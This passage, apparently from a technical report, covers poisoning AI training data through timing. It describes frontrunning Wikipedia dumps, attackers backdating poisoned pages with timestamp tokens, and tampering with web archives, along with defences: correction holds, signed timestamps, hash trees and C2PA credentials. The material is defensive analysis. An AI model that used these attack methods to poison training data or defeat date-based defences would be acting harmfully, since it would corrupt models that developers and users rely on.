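They put Δ at 2.5 hours for English Wikipedia. With the copying spread evenly over 24 hours, the formula protects 89.5% of articles.

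The remaining 10.5% isn't comparable with the 6.5% estimated without any defence, so the higher figure doesn't show that the defence makes things worse. The 6.5% is a cautious minimum for what an attacker could achieve, while the 10.5% is an estimate based on the average time to a reversion. Random order clearly takes away the attacker's advantage in timing, but the size of the gain is unknown. The formula also assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore an edit after someone undoes it.

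The other proposal is for Wikimedia to copy each article, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime before publishing the dump. Editors make about 50% of their reversions within five minutes of the bad edit and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would reduce the uncorrected share from about 50% to 10%. The corrections have to come from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove good text.

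More recent data suggest that a day may be too short. In May 2026, xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted how long reverted edits had lasted across all of Wikimedia's sites, about 467 million edits in total:

| Time until someone undid the edit | Share of reverted edits | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 48 hours | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| 48 hours to 7 days | 6.6% | 61.7% |
| 7 to 30 days | 8.4% | 70.1% |
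| 30 to 90 days | 6.9% | 77.1% |
| 90 days to a year | 9.5% | 86.6% |
| More than a year | 13.4% | 100% |

These figures don't refute the earlier 90%, because the two counts differ in coverage and method. The 2026 count includes dictionaries in small languages, where people often undo edits months later. It also includes every return to a page's exact earlier text, whether the edits in between were vandalism, honest mistakes or one side of an argument. The earlier count covered only English Wikipedia and matched each reversion with the latest edit before it, which makes the delays look shorter. The true figure for deliberate vandalism on English Wikipedia may lie between the two.

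In the same query, 35.4% of the reverted edits lasted into a later calendar month. Such an edit is still in place on the first of the month, when Wikimedia starts its dump, so its author doesn't need to time it.

Neither change would stop an edit that nobody undoes. Carlini and colleagues mention quiet articles, languages with few moderators, and changes that look harmless to a human reader. *Small edits, large models* (2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that improves the coverage of animal welfare with factual edits that follow Wikipedia's rules. The edits survived ordinary review, and the study found that they influenced language models. This wasn't an attack, but it shows that text can affect a model without giving editors a reason to remove it.

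### What Wikimedia has changed

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The dumps have changed a good deal since then, but mostly for other reasons.

In January 2026, the foundation decided to publish a new kind of export and to stop the mid-month dumps, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker. It deprecated two of the old XML files, one with the current version of every page and one with every page's full history. The old-style file of current articles, which many programs depend on, continues. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) gives two reasons for the new system, better service guarantees and the chance to switch off the old one.

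The new exports come from an internal table instead of the old dump program. The table receives edits about an hour after they happen. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* describes plans for daily and monthly comparisons with Wikipedia's own database to find edits that never reached the table. A bad edit, such as vandalism, would pass these checks if it was copied correctly.

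Carlini and colleagues' estimates therefore don't carry over directly to the new exports. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025) records a test in which the full history of English Wikipedia took about 26 hours to export. Nobody seems to have measured whether outsiders can still predict when a page's text becomes final. The start date is publicly known, since the export begins on the first of each month. Wikimedia doesn't appear to have adopted a random order or a waiting period for corrections.

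The new exports come with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A developer can use them to check that a download is complete and unaltered. The hashes don't help against frontrunning, because Wikimedia computes them after the export, when any bad edit is already in the file.

Even before Wikimedia introduces a hold, a developer who wants the articles as they stood on 1 June can download July's full history and see which of the June versions somebody has since undone. Comparing the revisions' hashes makes this easy, because a page restored to its earlier text has the same hash as before. In the bridge example, the developer would find that the attacker's version lasted 55 minutes and use the one from November 2019 instead. As with Wikimedia's hold, the developer should count only reversions by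 trusted editors.

### Correct dates and broken guarantees

In both attacks every recorded date can be accurate, but the dates fail for different reasons:

| | Linked image | Wikipedia article |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The image at an old address | The current text of an article |
| How long the change has to last | Until a developer downloads the image | Until the dump includes the article |
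| Who receives the poison | Developers who download while the attacker controls the domain | Everyone who uses that dump |
| What the old or recorded date describes | An earlier image | The attacker's own edit |
| What helps | A hash, or the download date | Time for editors to undo the edit |

For a linked image, the list entry correctly records when the maintainers found the link, but that date doesn't apply to the current image if someone has since replaced the original. A hash of the original image can reveal the replacement. In a Wikipedia dump, the revision date does apply to the exact text included, even if an attacker wrote it, so a hash would only confirm that the dump contains the attacker's text. The edit may be live only briefly, but a dump that captures it preserves it. Later dumps may be clean, but anyone still using the old one will have the attacker's edit in their data.

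A duration guarantee is meant to cover short attacks, such as a burst of bad edits before a single dump. Dating each article by its latest revision would put all the bad edits in the same month. But in Wang and Feizi's model, an edit also counts as removing the old version. Without the attack, the June 2022 dump would have contained the bridge article as it stood in November 2019, so the attacker has removed a sample with that date.

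If collection ends in June 2022, the inserted sample alone would give the attack an earliness and a duration of one month each. The removed sample raises both to 32 months. That is far beyond the 8 to 11 months of earliness that the HuffPost classifiers could withstand, and the duration guarantee no longer applies either.

This problem arises only if the developer keeps just the latest version of each article, as in *wikimedia_filtered*. A developer who works from the full history can also keep the 2019 version, so the attacker's edit adds a sample without removing one. However, this makes the collection much larger and fills it with nearly identical versions of the same article.

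## Timestamps that outsiders can check

A developer who relies on Pushshift's retrieval times or Common Crawl's capture times has to trust that nobody has altered those records since. A signed timestamp reduces the need for that trust because a separate organisation confirms that a file existed by a particular time, and anyone can check the confirmation later.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, first considered a service that keeps a dated copy of every document its clients send. But the service could read everything, would need a lot of storage, and might lose or misdate a document. So they had clients send only a hash of the document. The service adds the date and time, signs the result with its private key and sends it back, so it doesn't need to store anything. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

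### How an authority signs a date

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, turned this idea into an internet standard, usually called RFC 3161. It works as follows:

1. The client computes the file's hash.
2. The client sends the hash to a timestamp authority, along with the name of the hash method and, ideally, a large random number.
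3. The authority checks that it accepts the method and that the hash has the right length. It never receives the file.
4. The authority returns a signed token with the hash, the current time, a serial number and the client's random number.
5. The client checks the signature, the hash and the random number, which would not match if someone had sent an old token again. It also checks that the authority's certificate is still valid.

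Years later, anyone who has the file and the token can recompute the hash and check the signature. The token doesn't name the client, so it can't show who had the file.

The main weakness is the authority's signing key. Anyone who steals it can sign tokens with any date, and so can a dishonest authority. Adams and colleagues say nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, although a log of all the genuine tokens may help to identify the false ones. Another precaution is to get tokens from two authorities.

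Haber and Stornetta wanted to stop even a dishonest service from backdating, so they linked the certificates together. The certificate for request number n is

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here t is the time, id is the client's number, y is the document's hash and H is a hash function. Each certificate includes the previous client's hash, and the service also tells each client who came next. To insert a document into last year's sequence, the service would have to change certificates that other clients already hold. Someone who doubts a date can ask those clients for their certificates. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that a service could still invent a chain of false clients so long that the doubter would give up before checking them all. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later described an attack on the scheme by colluding parties.

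### One hash for a billion samples

A developer doesn't need a separate token for every training sample. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, showed how to combine many hashes into one by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on. For four samples with hashes h₁ to h₄, the final hash, or root, is

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).

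To prove that the third sample was included, its owner supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). A checker hashes the sample, combines the result with h₄, combines that with H(h₁, h₂), and compares the outcome with the root. Four samples need two extra hashes per proof, and each doubling of the collection adds one more. Thirty doublings are enough for 2³⁰ samples, or about 1.07 billion. If each hash is 32 bytes long, the proof for one sample takes

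30 × 32 = 960 bytes,

plus 30 bits to show whether each hash goes on the left or the right. The developer also has to keep the hashes of all the samples, about 34 gigabytes, to be able to produce a proof for any of them.

To date the root, a timestamp authority can sign it together with the time, or the developer can publish it somewhere that many people keep copies of. Bayer and colleagues suggested newspaper advertisements, because libraries preserve newspapers on microfilm. Similarly, a public log can publish a new root online every day. Outsiders have to save the roots and compare them, or the log's operator could replace an old one unnoticed.

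Hash methods can become unsafe, so timestamps also need to be renewed with a stronger method before the old one fails. The 2001 standard gives SHA-1 and MD5 as examples, and researchers have broken both. Common Crawl's index also uses SHA-1. Haber and Stornetta first proposed timestamping only the old certificate, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this because the new timestamp has to cover the document too.

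### What the proof covers

A valid proof shows that a file's exact bytes existed by a given time. If a developer published a collection's root in June 2015, an attacker can't add a page to that collection in 2026 without finding one that leads to the same root, which is infeasible if the hash function is secure.

The proof doesn't show that the content was new in June 2015, since someone could have written it decades earlier. It also doesn't show that the content is true or harmless, because the authority receives only a hash and would timestamp a poisoned page too.

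Timestamps can also reveal deletions. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company hash each day's documents into a log and have the log stamped every evening, so that it could later tell whether any had disappeared. A dataset's maintainer could do the same. If someone later removed a photo from 2015, its hash would still be in the log, and the developer would know that a sample from that year was missing.

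To show that a file did not exist before a certain time, its maker has to include something nobody could have predicted. Suppose a collector starts an archive file on 2 March 2026 by writing that day's closing share prices into it, and gets a token for the finished file on 4 March. The collector must have completed the file between those two times. The pages inside it may be much older, because anyone can put that day's share prices in the same file as a ten-year-old article.

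The limit applies to the content itself only if the unpredictable value is used in making the content. Haber and Stornetta gave the example of a telephone exchange that won't connect a call without a code from the previous call. A company's server could similarly include the hash of each chat message in the record of the next. That would fix the order in which the server recorded the messages, though a user could still paste in something old.

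### Files that exist but aren't public

Haber and Stornetta thought it was an advantage that inventors could prove they had an idea first without revealing it. This is a problem for a defender who counts time, because a sample's birth date is meant to show when it became available for collection, and a secret document can be timestamped before then.

Suppose an attacker writes 10,000 poisoned pages in March 2024, gets one timestamp token for the root of a hash tree covering them all, and publishes the pages in March 2026. Every page has a valid proof from 2024, two years before any collector could have found it. If a developer used the tokens as birth dates, the possible backdating b would be 24 months, more than any of the HuffPost predictions could withstand. The attacker could also prepare many versions and publish only the ones that turned out useful.

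This is still much harder than forging a commit date. Someone who first thinks of an attack in 2026 can't get a genuine token from 2015, and pages written in 2024 can't mention a product or a politician that nobody had heard of yet. If the attack counts as starting when the attacker began to prepare, the first half of Wang and Feizi's assumption still holds, but the defender can't know when that was.

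A timestamp that the collector obtained would be safer. If a collector stamps the root of each month's crawl, the attacker's pages first appear under the root for March 2026, even if they come with older tokens. The collector could still make a mistake that month, but nobody, including the collector, could add pages to an earlier month afterwards. This would especially help developers who build all their classifiers at once from someone else's archive.

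### The camera's time and the authority's time

Content Credentials are signed records of where a photo, video or other file came from, and the industry group C2PA writes the standard for them. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how a camera or editing program collects statements about a file, signs them and packages them in a manifest. One statement can be the time of capture, taken from the camera's clock. The signature shows that nobody has changed the statement since, but not that the clock was right.

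A timestamp authority has its own clock. C2PA (2025) lists trusted timestamp authorities separately from trusted signers. If a camera gives the capture date as 14 June 2023 and the authority's token is dated 10 March 2026, the photo may be almost three years old, or the owner may have set the camera's clock back on the morning of 10 March 2026. A defender should use the 2026 date.

C2PA uses trusted timestamps mainly to check whether a signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing. Suppose a thief steals a camera's signing key in May and the manufacturer cancels the certificate in June. In July, the thief can sign a false photo and claim that the camera took it in April, but can't get an honest authority to give it an April timestamp. The owner's photos from April remain valid if they have timestamps from before the theft.

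Cameras are often offline when they sign, so they can't always get a time-stamp token. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, another program can add a time-stamp manifest later. If a photographer spends two weeks without a connection, the trusted date may be two weeks late, but this error doesn't make the photo seem older than it is.

*RFC 9921*, published in February 2026 by the internet standards body IETF, defines how to attach the same RFC 3161 tokens to data signed in a compact format called COSE. The authority can stamp the finished signature, which shows that the signature existed by then. Alternatively, the signer can get a token for the content first and sign the two together. The signature must then be newer than the token, because nobody could have predicted the token's contents.

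### Web archives as witnesses

A web archive can also provide evidence of a page's date, as long as it shows visitors what it originally saved. *Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) showed that outsiders could change how old pages looked in the Wayback Machine. The researchers demonstrated this on a 2011 copy of reuters.com. The page used a file from a domain that nobody owned any more, so they bought the domain and used it to replace a headline and a picture for everyone who viewed the copy. The attack, which they then switched off, never changed the archive's stored data.

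When the Wayback Machine shows an old page, it has to change the page's links so that images and scripts load from its own copies. The attack worked because the archive missed some addresses that scripts put together while the page was loading, so visitors' browsers fetched those files from the live web. Another attack used files that the archive had never saved. An attacker who controlled a missing file's address could put a new file there and ask the archive to save it. The archive would then insert that file into the old page because it was the saved copy closest in date to the page.

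Lerner (2017), in *Measuring and Improving Security and Privacy on the Web*, tested archived copies of 2,692 sites that had at some point been among the 500 most popular, and found 73% open to at least one kind of attack. The share open to complete control without advance preparation is uncertain, because the results give 38% but the thesis's introduction gives 74% for complete control. Usually only the owner of one particular domain could carry out the attack. Lerner also checked 840 archived addresses cited in American legal documents and found 37 that someone could have completely controlled, but knew of no real attacks.

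The Internet Archive responded quickly by telling browsers not to load files from outside the archive. Its *Wayback Machine Playback… now with Timestamps!* (2017) announced a list of each page's images and scripts, showing how long before or after the page each one was saved. An expert can use this to spot a file from the wrong year, but most visitors probably never open the list.

These fixes weren't enough to stop publishers from changing copies of their own pages. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, tested eight archives using websites they had built. At seven, including the Wayback Machine, they could alter a copy after the archive had saved it. The Wayback Machine's rule against outside files didn't cover some of its own pages, such as error pages, so a script hidden in the saved copy could open one and load new content through it. In another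 attack, the saved page requested a script dated 2050. The archive supplied the version closest to that date, so the publisher could change the old page again at any time by having the archive save a newer script.

Within weeks, Perma.cc, an archive run by a Harvard library group, fixed the fault that let in outside files. The Internet Archive told Kirchner and colleagues in May 2025 that it was still considering their findings.

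None of these attacks changes the file that the archive first saved. *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (DSHR's Blog, 2017) therefore recommends that anyone with an important use for an archived page rely on the stored source, not on the page as a browser displays it. Developers can avoid these attacks by extracting training text from the stored files. If they copy it from archived pages opened in a browser, they may get text written this year but dated 2011.

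Stored files have a different weakness, which is that a website can send an archive content that other visitors don't see. Kirchner and colleagues found that a website could do this to all eight archives by recognising their crawlers. The archive's date would be correct for the content it received, but that content may never have been on the public page.

### When the archive changes its own copies

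Archive.today, which removes all scripts, was the only archive where publishers couldn't change saved pages. In February 2026, English Wikipedia stopped accepting it as a source of archived links (The Signpost, 2026). According to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, Wikipedia editors had found evidence that the site's operator altered archived pages to discredit the blogger Jani Patokallio. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today website* reports that the altered pages included copies of someone else's blog post, which Patokallio had mentioned in an article about the site.

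An independent timestamp of the stored page's hash, made beforehand, would have exposed such changes. WS-DL's *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) describes a private archive whose copy of a NASA page on carbon dioxide changed between July and October 2017. A timestamp from July would have shown that the October version was different. The hash has to cover the stored file, because the displayed page can change for harmless reasons, such as a new browser.

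Without a timestamp, the next best check is to compare several archives. When the broadcaster Joy-Ann Reid claimed that hackers had added offensive posts to the Wayback Machine's copies of an old blog, reporters found the same posts at the Library of Congress and archive.today. DSHR's Blog considered this strong evidence against tampering, since a hacker would have had to break into all three archives. But the Library of Congress used the same capture technology as the Wayback Machine and differed only in how it stored the pages. Archive.today used different technology for both capture and storage, which made it the more independent check. The Wayback Machine's copies also became unavailable during the dispute, because the archive automatically followed an exclusion rule in the live blog's robots.txt file.

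### Timestamps in training pipelines

It is unclear whether any developer's training pipeline recorded or checked signed timestamps in 2025 or 2026. Doing so would add little overhead, since one token can cover a whole month's data. Keeping the original files would be harder. Developers often resize images and extract text from pages, and the results no longer match the original hashes. A developer would have to check the proofs before this processing and keep a record of which original each sample came from.

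Timestamps also can't confirm the original dates of existing collections. If Common Crawl had its 2015 files stamped today, the tokens would prove only that the files existed in 2026. A developer who started stamping each month's data in January 2027 would need until the end of 2028 to collect 24 months of stamped data, the span used in the HuffPost experiment.
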